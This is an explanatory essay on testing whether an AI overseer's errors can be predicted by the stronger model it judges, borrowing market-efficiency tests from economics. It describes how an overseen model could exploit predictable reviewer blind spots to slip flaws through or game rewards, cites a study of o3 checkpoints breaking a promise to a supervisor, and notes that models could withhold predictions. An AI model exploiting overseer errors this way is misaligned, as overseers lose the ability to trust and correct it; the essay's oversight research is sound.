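# Testing whether an AI overseer makes errors that a stronger model can predict

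## What it means for an overseer's errors to be unpredictable

In AI safety, an overseer is a person, model or procedure that judges the work of an AI system. Developers increasingly use AI systems as overseers because models now produce more work than people can read. The system being judged is often more capable than its overseer. Any overseer will make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether the system it judges can predict them. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, call an estimate *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer if that observer cannot predict its errors. The idea comes from economics, where it describes prices. No established programme tests AI overseers against this standard, and the ideas needed for one are spread across alignment theory, finance and the evaluation of forecasts.

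Suppose a strong model writes changes to a company's software, and a weaker model reviews each one and gives a probability that it contains a serious flaw. The reviewer gives 5% to 1,000 changes, and 50 of them turn out to have a serious flaw. The reviewer is *calibrated*, at least at this level, because 5% of the changes it rated at 5% were flawed. But suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes involve concurrency (several parts of a program running at once, with the risk that they interfere), and that 30 of those 100 are flawed, against 20 of the other 900. The strong model can pick out the concurrent changes in advance and has a good idea how often they are flawed, so it can predict that 5% is much too low for that group, even though it can't tell which 30 are flawed.

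In this example, the weaker model is the overseer and the stronger one is the *overseen model*. Write *p* for the overseer's probability that a change has a serious flaw, and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the change has such a flaw and 0 if it does not. The *residual* is *Y* − *p*, so when the overseer gives a change 5%, the residual is 0.95 if the change is flawed and −0.05 if it is sound. The residuals average zero over all 1,000 changes, but 0.25 over the 100 concurrent changes. The *challenger* tries to predict the residuals by stating a rival probability *q* (say, 30% for the concurrent changes and about 2% for the rest). The part of the residuals that it can predict in advance is its *edge*. Here the challenger is the overseen model, though it could be another model or a person. The challenger's *information set* is everything it may know before it states *q*. An overseer has *relative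 epistemic efficiency* in a given domain when a given challenger, with a given information set, cannot predict the direction of the overseer's errors in that domain.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

Predictable errors do the most damage when the overseer's scores are used to train the overseen model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Suppose the reward for a code change is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the overseer's estimate of the chance of a flaw, and the model can do some job either plainly, with a real flaw risk of 2%, or with concurrency, at 30%. If the overseer gives the plain version 6% and the concurrent version 5%, training favours the concurrent version. The model will find this pattern by trial and error, even if it never puts it into words. Errors do less harm when they are unconnected with anything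 the model can control. If the overseer's estimates are sometimes ten points too high and sometimes ten points too low in this way, the model learns more slowly but is not steered towards worse code.

Models can also deliberately aim at the grader's judgement, and there is evidence that training makes them more willing to do so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that described either a grader that rewards finishing the task or one that rewards honesty. The copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to get the job done. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after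 the task-completion documents and 9% after the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This experiment tested what models do when they are told what a grader rewards. It did not test whether a model can work out a real grader's blind spots by itself, which a test of predictability has to measure.

The same errors matter when the overseer only approves work and nobody trains on its scores. If every change that the overseer gives less than a 10% probability of being flawed goes live without human review, 30% of the concurrent changes that go live this way will be flawed. A model trying to get a flaw past the overseer would then have an obvious reason to put it in a concurrent change.

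AI review of AI-written code is already routine. At OpenAI a model reviews every proposed code change, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), from the same team, describes a separate agent that takes the user's place in approving or denying actions that would take a coding agent outside its sandbox, the closed-off space in which it works. In the 2025 work, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the overseer is not the weaker model. Even so, in a test limited to bugs that people had already identified, the reviewer caught a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in model-written code. This gap leads to a predictable error if whoever reads the reviews puts equal trust in a report of no bugs for both kinds of code.

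Trębacz and colleagues also asked whether the model learns to get around its own checks, but they write that they have "no clean direct measurement" of this. Review comments led the author to change the code 46% of the time when the model alone had written the change under review, and 53% of the time when a person had. They took this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on both. But the comparison counts only the comments the reviewer made, so it would miss a flaw that the model had placed where the reviewer tends not to comment.

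### What economists mean by an efficient price

Share traders are in the challenger's position, since they beat the market only if they can predict where a price is wrong. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, explains why this is hard. If investors could foresee that a share now at $100 would stand at $150 in a year, they would buy it today and push up the price until the share was no longer attractive. The foreseeable part of the rise therefore happens at once, and the price then moves in response to news. A risky share still has to pay more on average than a safe one, so some upward drift is compatible with an efficient market.

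A well-documented pattern in American share prices has faded, as this reasoning would suggest. In the 1990s, shares of companies added to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained an average of 7.4% beyond their normal return. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) puts the average gain over the past decade at under 1%, although far more money now follows the index. One likely cause is that traders learned to buy before the announcement, but the decline alone does not prove this.

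*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Fama noted that this definition is too general to test unless one specifies which information is meant and what prices would look like if they reflected it. He sorted the existing tests into three forms by their information sets. The right-hand column below gives a proposed counterpart of each form for an AI overseer. These counterparts are not from Fama, who wrote only about share prices.

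| Form | Information in the market test | Counterpart for an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | The overseer's past probabilities and how those cases turned out |
| Semi-strong | Everything obviously public, such as earnings reports and stock splits | Everything the overseer could have examined too: the task, the code, the test results |
| Strong | Everything anyone knows, insiders included | Everything the overseen model has, including its own reasoning while it wrote the code |

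Fama judged the weak and semi-strong forms to be close to the truth for American shares. Daily price changes did depend slightly on earlier ones, but commissions would have wiped out the gains of anyone who traded on this. The strong form failed for specialists on the stock exchanges, who could see other people's unfilled orders and made money from them, and for company insiders, who sometimes had news about their firms before anyone else.

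One of the studies he reviewed, by Myron Scholes, shows the semi-strong form holding and the strong form failing in the same data. Scholes found that when large blocks of shares were sold, prices fell furthest if the seller was the company itself or one of its officers. Insiders had six days to report such a sale, and on average the price had fully adjusted by then. So the market absorbed the information quickly, but the insiders had still known something that the earlier price did not reflect. Professional investors without inside access did much worse. Of 115 mutual funds that Michael Jensen followed from 1955 to 1964, 58 fell short of a passive benchmark even after he added back their published expenses (except brokerage commissions), which is about what one would expect of managers with no special knowledge. An overseen model resembles the insider more than the fund manager, because it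 was there when the code was written.

An efficient price can still be badly wrong. In an essay for Chicago Booth, John Cochrane complains about people who cite a crash as proof that markets are inefficient, when the theory's main prediction is that nobody can foresee price movements, including crashes. By the same reasoning, an overseer that gives a change a 5% chance of being flawed has not failed just because that change brings down the whole system, since one in twenty such changes should be flawed. The size of an error can even be predictable. Fama notes that large daily price changes tend to precede further large changes, "but of unpredictable sign". Similarly, an overseer that answers 50% is certain to be off by 50 percentage points, but a challenger gains nothing from knowing this unless it can predict the direction of the error.

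A price can also look efficient but be wrong in a more worrying way. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Beechey, Gruen and Vickery, 2000), a survey for the Reserve Bank of Australia, concludes that prices at times stray far from what the underlying assets justify and stay there for extended periods. Ordinary tests of predictability can miss this entirely. The survey explains that if the gap opens and closes slowly, the price still responds quickly to news, and its movements over weeks or months look almost the same as those in an efficient market. An AI overseer might similarly make errors that no available challenger can detect, or that show only in outcomes that take years to arrive.

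The survey also notes that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to pay for it, and then it would not get into prices. In a more realistic version of the hypothesis, prices reflect information only until collecting more costs as much as it earns. Anyone who applies this standard to an overseer will probably have to tolerate slightly predictable errors for the same reason.

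### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, applied the idea to AI systems. He defines epistemic efficiency in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article in the online alignment and mathematics encyclopedia Arbital, as "You cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". The definition applies within a particular domain and relative to a particular observer, the "you", so a share price can be efficient relative to an amateur but not relative to the company's finance director.

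His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might well not know the exact number, but a person would still be foolish to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. The superintelligence can follow the same reasoning that led the person to expect an overestimate, and correct its estimate accordingly.

Yudkowsky separates this from *instrumental efficiency*, which concerns choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so when it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Market prices lack this property because a price is an estimate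 of value and involves no choice between plans. An overseer needs epistemic efficiency. The reviewing model might be unable to write good concurrent code, and so fall far short of the overseen model instrumentally, yet give flaw probabilities whose errors the overseen model can't predict.

In the discussion under the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. He took the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way", while the systems people worry about are smarter in some ways, and he saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system goes from one to the other. A reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. If epistemic efficiency did require being smarter in every way, a weaker overseer could never be efficient relative to a stronger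 model. Restricting the claim to one domain and one information set makes this possible to some extent, depending on the task.

### Asking it of the weaker party

Yudkowsky was describing superintelligences as humans would see them. The stronger party makes the estimates, and the weaker party cannot predict their errors. In oversight of a stronger model, the weaker party makes the estimates, and it is much harder to keep their errors unpredictable to the stronger one. One commenter on Arbital argues that a superintelligence would be efficient because, if it corrects any bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting the errors in its own estimates, it would already have removed any error that a human could predict. A weak overseer may also correct every bias it knows about, but the overseen model may be better than the overseer at predicting the overseer's own errors, in which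 case the argument fails.

The mechanism that keeps markets efficient does not help much either. A trader who finds a price too low buys, which raises the price. An overseen model that finds a flaw probability too low gains by producing more work of that kind, and the overseer's probability does not change until somebody retrains or corrects the overseer. Arbital describes a similar case in corporations. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whose failings many traders had recognised for years. The mistake lasted because the traders could not profit from correcting it inside the company. There is therefore no general reason to expect a weaker overseer to be efficient, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular one is.

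The idea of requiring an overseer to be efficient goes back at least to *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), which lists Yudkowsky's article as required reading. An agent A produces an action *y* and receives a reward *B*(*y*) from an overseer B, who wants A to maximise *U*(*y*), the real value of the action. If *B*(*y*) is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to A, then from A's point of view maximising the reward is the same as maximising the real value.

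Efficiency means that, for any action A might choose, A's best guess at the difference *B*(*y*) − *U*(*y*) is zero. The reward A expects from each action then equals the real value A expects from it, so the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. If A can instead predict an error *e*(*y*), its expected reward is the expected value plus *e*(*y*), and it gains reward by moving towards actions with a large *e*(*y*), even when their value is lower.

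The two ways of writing the same code change are an example. Let the real value be the chance that the change is sound. The plain version has a real value of 0.98, but the overseer underrates it by 0.04, so its expected reward is 0.94. The concurrent version has a real value of only 0.70, but the overseer overrates it by 0.25, so its expected reward is 0.95. The error *e*(*y*) is the same quantity as the challenger's edge.

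Two details of the argument matter for testing. The condition has to hold for every action A could take, including those it has never taken, because training will move A towards whichever actions the overseer overrates. An error of the same size on every action does no harm through the reward, since it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but it still counts as an edge and lets bad work through when the overseer approves everything below a fixed probability.

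In jessicat's setting, the condition is hard to meet even though the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have thoughts on the way to its action that the overseer never has. For example, an agent that solves a whole Sudoku but submits only a few squares has good reason to think they are right, while an overseer that sees only those squares may be unable to tell. On some tasks, no overseer could do better. Showing the overseer the agent's reasoning along with the action, which jessicat considers, would close this information gap but require some understanding of how the agent works internally.

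A weaker overseer must also compensate for its lower skill, but checking work sometimes takes much less effort than producing it. Writing a correct code change can require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one well-chosen test. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of the known severe bugs with a small fraction of the computation that the generator had used.

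Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a closely related standard for when an overseer is better informed than the computation it oversees. An onlooker who learns both sets of estimates should continue to trust the overseer's. If the overseer puts the chance of a flaw at 5% and the overseen model puts it at 30%, the onlooker should stay at 5%. The code reviewer fails this standard on concurrent changes, where the onlooker would do well to move to 30%. Christiano doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question. He argues that this would be too demanding, since even learning a true fact will make some of one's other estimates less accurate.

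Christiano's overseer is in an easier position than the reviewer, because it may consult the computation it judges and, in the case he mostly has in mind, is slightly more powerful than that computation. His condition also depends on the onlooker, since onlookers who start with different beliefs may reach different verdicts about the same overseer. Testing relative efficiency does not require an onlooker when outcomes are available, because anyone can collect the cases where *p* and *q* differ and count how many of the changes turned out to be flawed.

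## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Counting the flawed changes shows little unless the tester has said beforehand what result would count against the overseer. Suppose a challenger predicts some of a code reviewer's errors. The reviewer's developer could reply that the challenger had read files the reviewer never saw, used a thousand times as much computing power, or had an advantage too small to matter. Any of these replies might be fair, but a developer who can choose among them after the test can explain away any unfavorable result.

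Economists had the same trouble with Fama's phrase "fully reflect". In his 2026 lecture slides on *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Francesco Franzoni explains that they can test whether anyone could make abnormal profits (more than fair compensation for the risk) by trading on a stated body of information. Testing an overseer requires fixing six things in advance. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for the code reviewer.

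| To fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Changes the overseen model submits to one company's payment software, in the mix it now produces |
| Outcome | Whether engineers find a serious flaw within 90 days |
| Challenger | The overseen model |
| Information set | Everything the reviewer sees, the reviewer's probability, and 5,000 earlier changes with their outcomes |
| Computing budget | One hour of computing per change, with no further training |
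| Largest tolerated edge | 2 percentage points, averaged over the domain |

### What the challenger may know and how hard it may look

Michael Jensen, the economist who had followed the 115 mutual funds, put market efficiency in a testable form in 1978. By his definition, a market is efficient with respect to a set of information if nobody can make economic profits by trading on that information. Economic profit is what remains after subtracting all costs and an allowance for risk. Frahm (2013), in *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure*, quotes this definition and a later extension by the econometricians Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger.

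Jensen's wording doesn't specify how a trader turns information into a forecast. Timmermann and Granger therefore added to the definition the forecasting models that traders have and their *search technologies*, the methods by which they pick one model out of many. Someone who runs a modern neural network over share prices from 1960 may well find a pattern, but no trader could have found it that way in 1960, so the pattern does not show that the market was inefficient then. For AI overseers, the search technology can change within months, so a reviewer that passes the test against one model may fail against the next if that model has better search methods.

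Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, also stress that a test of market efficiency has to find opportunities that traders could have used in real time. Hindsight can make even a perfect forecaster look biased. Franzoni's slides describe a model by Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel in which investors make the best possible use of past data to learn how company characteristics affect future cash flows. Suppose the true effect of profitability is 1, but the investors have too little data to be sure and cautiously estimate 0.6. Shares in profitable companies will then turn out to have been too cheap, and a researcher with the whole record will find that profitability "predicted" their returns. The investors could not have avoided this error, because the data that revealed it came later.

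The information set therefore needs a cutoff date. The challenger must state its probability before anyone knows the outcome, and it may study only earlier cases whose outcomes were known by then. The tester should also decide whether the challenger may study more of these cases than the overseer did. If so, it might win only because it had more data.

In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2011) call a market efficient with respect to certain computing resources, such as memory, if no strategy limited to those resources makes a profit. They prove that for any amount of memory, there is a market that is efficient for traders with that much memory but inefficient for traders who can remember one more step.

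The smallest example is a price that follows a three-day cycle. On each of the first two days, it moves up or down by 1 at random. On the third, it rises if those two moves were in the same direction and falls otherwise. A trader who remembers only the previous day's move can do no better than chance, while one who remembers the previous two days' moves can predict every third day correctly and the others only at chance. A reviewer's errors could follow a similar rule. If it underrates a code change when exactly one of two features is present and overrates it otherwise, a challenger that checks one feature at a time may find no pattern in the errors.

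In the same model, weak traders can create opportunities for stronger ones. Trading on a correct forecast shrinks the predicted price move, while trading on a wrong one enlarges the actual move. In one repeating pattern of seven moves, traders who remember two days reduce six of the moves to zero but increase the seventh from 3 to 5. This spike does not form when the traders remember three days. Similarly, a developer who corrects only the errors that a weak challenger can find might leave bigger ones for a stronger challenger.

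### How much error to tolerate

In a 1991 sequel to his survey, Fama credits Jensen with the more realistic version of efficiency, in which prices keep some error because information is costly. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), show how much error could remain. In their model, traders can pay a cost *c* to learn part of an asset's return in advance, while the other part is unknowable. The trades of those who pay move the price, and other traders can infer some of the information from it for free. The more the price reveals, the less traders gain by paying, so the market settles at what Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where traders who pay and traders who don't do equally well.

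They work out how much the price leaves hidden in one fully solved example. As a share of the variance in the learnable part of the return, it is

(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*,

where *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unknowable part. With *a* = 1, *n* = 1 and *c* = 0.05, the price leaves about 10.5% hidden. Halving the cost brings this down to about 5.1%. If the same holds for overseers, the tolerated edge should shrink as it gets cheaper to look for errors.

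But the cost argument only partly carries over to overseers. In a market, the trader who pays for the search also collects the profit, so competition determines how much error remains. No similar pressure sets the level of an overseer's errors, so its developer has to choose one. Excusing an edge just because it is expensive to find would also be unsafe. A high cost of search might deter a person who wants to slip one flaw past the reviewer, but a model in reinforcement learning searches as part of a training run that the developer is already paying for. The tolerance should therefore depend mainly on how much harm an edge of that size could do.

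### The exact condition

Write *Z* for the challenger's information set. An overseer is exactly efficient relative to that challenger if

E[*Y* | *Z*, *p*] = *p*.

E stands for an average over the domain, and the bar means "given". Among cases that look the same to the challenger and to which the overseer gave the same probability, the share that turn out bad must equal that probability. Calibration is the weaker condition E[*Y* | *p*] = *p*, which groups cases only by the overseer's probability, regardless of what the challenger could see.

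The condition includes *p* because the overseer may have information the challenger lacks. Suppose the challenger estimates a 10% chance that a change is flawed, while the overseer has run an extra test and estimates 90%. If nine in ten such changes turn out to be flawed, the difference is not an error, and a sensible challenger would move to 90% after seeing the overseer's estimate. The challenger has an edge only if it can improve on *p* after seeing it.

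A recent result about trading has the same structure. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, finds that when signals are normally distributed and forecasts are correctly fitted, additional computing power is worth only as much to a trader as the information it yields beyond the current price, the trader's own clue and a basic analysis of public data. Repeating competitors' analysis earns less once the price reflects it. In simulated markets where neural networks trade, the gain from upgrading to a stronger network fell by 44% as more traders adopted strong ones.

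How much the price improves a forecast also depends on the forecaster. As strong networks spread in these markets, the improvement from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for an outside observer with little computing power and shrank by 6.8% for a well-equipped one. Shimao found a similar gap in historical data on American companies' earnings. Current market information, including the share price, cut the squared error of a simple forecasting model by 0.60% but that of a richer model by only 0.14%. An overseer's probability might likewise help a weak challenger a lot and a strong one very little, which is another reason to fix the computing budget.

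The code reviewer is calibrated but fails the exact condition. A simpler case shows how such a failure reduces accuracy. Suppose a *monitor*, an overseer that watches an AI system's actions for bad behaviour, assigns each of 1,000 cases a 10% probability of being bad, and 100 of them are bad. The monitor is calibrated, but the challenger can sort the cases into two halves, one with 90 bad cases and the other with 10.

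| | Riskier half | Safer half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Bad cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Monitor's *p* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Challenger's *q* | 18% | 2% | 10% on average |
| Edge | +8 points | −8 points | 0 on average |
| Monitor's Brier score | 0.1540 | 0.0260 | 0.0900 |
| Challenger's Brier score | 0.1476 | 0.0196 | 0.0836 |

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The monitor is off by 0.9 on each of the 100 bad cases and by 0.1 on each of the other 900, which gives (100 × 0.81 + 900 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.0900. The challenger lowers this by 0.0064, or about 7%.

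The challenger's sorting is valuable even though the gain looks small. Suppose people have time to check 500 of the 1,000 cases. The monitor rates all the cases alike, so they might as well choose at random, and they would catch about 50 of the bad ones. With the challenger's sorting, they would catch 90.

### Efficiency and accuracy

An exactly efficient overseer is at least as accurate, in squared error, as any predictor that anyone could build from *Z* and *p*. To see why, let *g* be such a predictor and split its error into two parts, *Y* − *g* = (*Y* − *p*) + (*p* − *g*). Squaring gives

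(*Y* − *g*)² = (*Y* − *p*)² + 2(*Y* − *p*)(*p* − *g*) + (*p* − *g*)².

Now average over a group of cases in which *Z* and *p* are the same. Within the group *p* − *g* is a constant, because *g* depends only on *Z* and *p*, and the exact condition makes *Y* − *p* average zero. The middle term therefore vanishes in every group, and over the whole domain

E[(*Y* − *g*)²] = E[(*Y* − *p*)²] + E[(*p* − *g*)²].

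The last term cannot be negative, so *g* cannot score better than *p*. Any departure from the overseer's probabilities worsens the Brier score by the average squared size of the departure.

If the overseer is not efficient, a similar calculation gives the most a challenger can gain. The challenger's best possible prediction is *m* = E[*Y* | *Z*, *p*], which lowers the Brier score by E[(*m* − *p*)²], the average squared edge. In the monitor example, the edge is 0.08 in one direction or the other on every case, so the score falls by 0.08² = 0.0064, as shown in the table.

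An overseer can beat its challenger without being efficient. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example meant for another purpose. A person thinks the chance of rain is 50%. She believes that a certain forecaster is much too timid, so that rain is certain when it gives a 60% chance and impossible when it gives 40%.

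If she is right, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.16, while her own forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster is more accurate than she is, yet she can predict every one of its errors. She should answer 100% when it forecasts 60% and 0% when it forecasts 40%.

The reverse argument holds for an overseer that is at least as accurate as *every* predictor built from *Z* and *p*. One of those predictors is *m*, and the overseer can match its accuracy only by being equal to it. But comparing only the overseer's Brier score with the challenger's can miss a large edge. The tester also has to check whether some combination of *p* and *q* beats *p* alone, and even a challenger less accurate than the overseer may be part of such a combination.

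### Allowing for small errors

No real overseer is likely to meet the exact condition, so a usable test needs an approximate one. Let *f* be a *test function*, a rule that turns what the challenger knows into a number between −1 and 1. The overseer is efficient to within ε if

|E[*f*(*Z*, *p*)(*Y* − *p*)]| ≤ ε

for every test function *f* that the challenger can compute.

One can read *f* as a betting strategy. A ticket costs *p*, the overseer's probability that a case is bad, and pays 1 if the case turns out bad. The challenger buys one ticket when *f* is 1 and sells one when *f* is −1, and values in between are smaller stakes. The average of *f*(*Y* − *p*) is the challenger's average profit per case, and the overseer passes if no strategy available to the challenger averages more than ε.

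A challenger betting against the monitor makes nothing on average if it buys a ticket on every case, because the monitor's errors cancel out. If it buys in the riskier half and sells in the safer half, it makes 0.08 per case, so the monitor would pass with a tolerance of 0.10 but fail with the 0.02 in the first table. When the challenger can compute any function of *Z* and *p*, its highest average profit equals the average absolute value of the edge.

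All six choices appear in this condition. The domain determines what E averages over, *Y* is the outcome, *Z* is the information set, and ε is the tolerance. The challenger and its computing budget determine which test functions count. In the three-day market, the rule that compares the last two moves is a test function for a trader who remembers two days, but not for one who remembers only one.

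The approximate condition also limits how far the challenger can be ahead in accuracy. For any prediction *g* that it can compute,

E[(*Y* − *p*)²] − E[(*Y* − *g*)²] = 2E[(*g* − *p*)(*Y* − *p*)] − E[(*g* − *p*)²].

The difference *g* − *p* lies between −1 and 1, so it is a test function, and the first term on the right is at most 2ε. The challenger therefore cannot lower the Brier score by more than 2ε. This limit is usually loose. For the monitor, ε would have to be at least 0.08, which gives a limit of 0.16, but the challenger's actual gain is 0.0064.

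Small gains in the Brier score deserve attention. An edge of 2 percentage points on every case lowers the score by only 0.0004, which may take a very large number of cases to detect. A tester who sets a tolerance in percentage points but looks for an obvious difference in Brier scores will miss edges well above that tolerance.

E is an average over the domain, so a large error on a rare type of case adds little to it. In the earlier code-review example, the reviewer underrates the concurrent changes by 25 points, but these are only a tenth of the total. It overrates the rest by nearly 3 points, so the average size of the edge is 0.05. If training led the model to make half its changes concurrent, with the same flaw rates, the average would rise to about 0.14 even though the reviewer had not changed. The domain should therefore include the mix of cases the model could move to, or the tester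 should apply the tolerance separately to each type of case the model can choose to produce.

### Christiano's version: an onlooker's trust

All of this assumes that someone eventually learns the outcomes. Christiano's standard in *Towards formalizing universality*, that an onlooker who learns both sets of estimates should keep trusting the overseer's, does without them. Write 𝔼 for the onlooker's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those of the computation it oversees. The overseer *dominates* the computation, from the onlooker's point of view, if

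𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of expectations that the onlooker might learn. Christiano warns that the condition becomes tricky when *X* itself depends on what the overseer or the computation does.

In the monitor example, let *X* be the outcome *Y*, and let Φ be the fact that the monitor's estimate is 10% and the challenger's is 18%. Dominance requires the onlooker to expect 10%. An onlooker who has watched the challenger sort earlier cases will expect 18%, so for this onlooker the monitor does not dominate. An onlooker who thinks the challenger is guessing will stay at 10%, and has no reason here to deny that the monitor dominates. Christiano illustrates this dependence on the onlooker with a debate between AI systems judged by a human, Alice. From his point of view, the debate cannot meet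 his standard unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

Christiano accepts a standard that depends on an observer's beliefs because he thinks it removes the reason for worry. If the computation devises a plan to trick the overseer, an observer from whose perspective the overseer dominates the computation will not expect the plan to work. He admits that this is not as good as knowing that the plan will fail. He also notes that a search through many computations may find one that does trick the overseer, so he proposes applying the condition to the whole process, including the search. Reinforcement learning is such a search, so the overseer would have to dominate the training process as well as the resulting model.

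If we replace the onlooker's beliefs with observed frequencies, dominance for the outcome *Y* becomes a version of the exact condition. Among the cases where the overseer assigned probability *p* to a bad outcome and the challenger assigned *q*, the share that turn out bad must be *p*, regardless of who counts them.

Using frequencies in place of an onlooker's beliefs has drawbacks. Frequencies exist only for questions that someone eventually settles and for the kinds of cases in the record, whereas an onlooker can have beliefs about a single unprecedented case. Frequencies also do not show why an overseer was right. Christiano's onlooker may trust an estimate that took a lot of work and distrust an identical wild guess, but a tester who has only the records must score them equally.

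The biggest loss in a test on frequencies is that it misses what the overseen model knows but does not reveal. Christiano's overseer has to compete with any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to the computation, stated or not. If a chess program makes a move that only makes sense because it wins a piece, we can ascribe to the program the belief that the move wins a piece, even though the program never states it. The test uses the *q* that the challenger reports, so a model that withholds a better prediction will make its overseer look more efficient than it is.

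### Total trust

Philosophers have asked a related question: when should one person defer to another's opinions? Kevin Dorst and co-authors proposed a condition called *total trust*, which Herrmann and colleagues apply to the decision to delegate to an AI system. A principal (the person who might delegate) totally trusts an agent if

E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*. E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. If she learns that the agent expects at least *t*, she expects at least *t* too.

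Dorst and co-authors proved that, if an agent has the same goals as the principal and would face the same choices, the principal will be willing to let it decide *any* problem for her if and only if she totally trusts it.

Total trust is less demanding than efficiency in one respect, because it allows predictable errors. Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states of the world, A and B, which the principal thinks equally likely. The agent gives A a probability of 80% when A is true and 10% when B is true. Suppose the principal is offered a bet that wins 1 if she names the right state and loses 1 otherwise. She expects to break even if she chooses for herself, and is certain to win 1 if she lets the agent choose. She totally trusts the agent. But she knows that its 80% should be 100% and its 10% should be 0%, so she can predict both errors.

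In another respect, total trust is very demanding, because it covers every problem the agent might have to decide. Herrmann and colleagues think it rarely holds in practice. If the agent's goals might differ from the principal's, delegating everything requires even more. The principal would have to share the agent's preferences between any two options once she knew what it believed and wanted. Herrmann and colleagues find that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational under much weaker conditions, because greater accuracy can make up for some difference in goals. An overseer that only approves or rejects code changes has this kind of narrow job, so it needs to be reliable only on that question and in the domain the tester has fixed.

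Total trust also compares the agent only with the person considering relying on it. A developer may know the monitor's record but be unable to tell the riskier half of the cases from the safer half. When the monitor estimates a 10% chance that a case is bad, she expects 10% too, so she has every reason to trust it on that question, even though the challenger has an edge of 8 percentage points on every case.

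## Deciding whether the standard can be met for a given task

An overseer far more capable than the model it judges may still fail the test, because the model can know things about its work that the overseer can't learn from the work itself. Alignment researchers call this the *informed oversight problem*, and a tester should check for it before spending money on a test.

### What the agent knows and the overseer cannot compute

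In jessicat's Sudoku example, the agent solves the whole puzzle but submits only part of its solution. A newspaper Sudoku has only one solution, which a computer finds immediately, so the example needs a much larger puzzle with many solutions. It could be a grid 100 squares wide, where every row, column and 10-by-10 block must contain each of 100 symbols once. The agent submits 500 squares of its solution. The submission is good if at least one complete solution contains those squares, and the agent knows that one does.

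The overseer can check that no two of the agent's squares break a rule, but a contradiction may still turn up later. If it solves the puzzle itself, its solution will almost certainly differ from the agent's, so it can't use that solution to judge the agent's squares. To settle the question, it would have to look for a way to complete the grid from those squares, and no known method does this quickly for every large grid.

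Suppose the agent solves 60 of every 100 puzzles and guesses plausible squares for the other 40, and almost none of those guesses lead to a solution. The overseer can do no better than give each submission a 60% chance of being good. That estimate is calibrated, but the agent can predict that it is 40 points too low for the puzzles it solved and nearly 60 points too high for the rest. If the agent's reward is the overseer's probability, it earns 0.6 whether it solves a puzzle or guesses. Guessing takes less work, so an agent that also tries to save effort will stop solving puzzles.

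In jessicat's other example, the gap is easier to measure. A *one-way function*, such as SHA-256, is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The agent's task is to submit a string that the function produces from an input beginning with 111. If the rest of the input, *x*, is 128 bits long, very few strings qualify. The agent picks an *x*, puts 111 in front of it and runs the function once. The overseer sees only the resulting string. To check whether it qualifies, the overseer could try every possible *x*, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and at a trillion tries a second this would take about ten billion billion years. Being smarter does not help the overseer unless it can find a weakness in the function.

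### Proving that work is good or bad

In both examples, the agent can settle the matter by giving the overseer more information. If it provides the complete grid, the overseer can check its 300 rows, columns and blocks. If it provides *x*, the overseer can run the function once and compare the results. A commenter under jessicat's article points out that the overseer can easily get the agent to do this by refusing to reward work submitted without proof.

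This fails if we reverse the string task and call a string good when *no* short *x* produces it. The agent should now draw its 256 bits at random, which produces a bad string with probability about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. A cheating agent picks an *x* and submits the function's output, which looks just as random. Revealing *x* would prove that the string is bad, but only the cheating agent has it. An honest agent has no short proof that its string is good, and a cheating agent can also claim to have drawn its bits at random.

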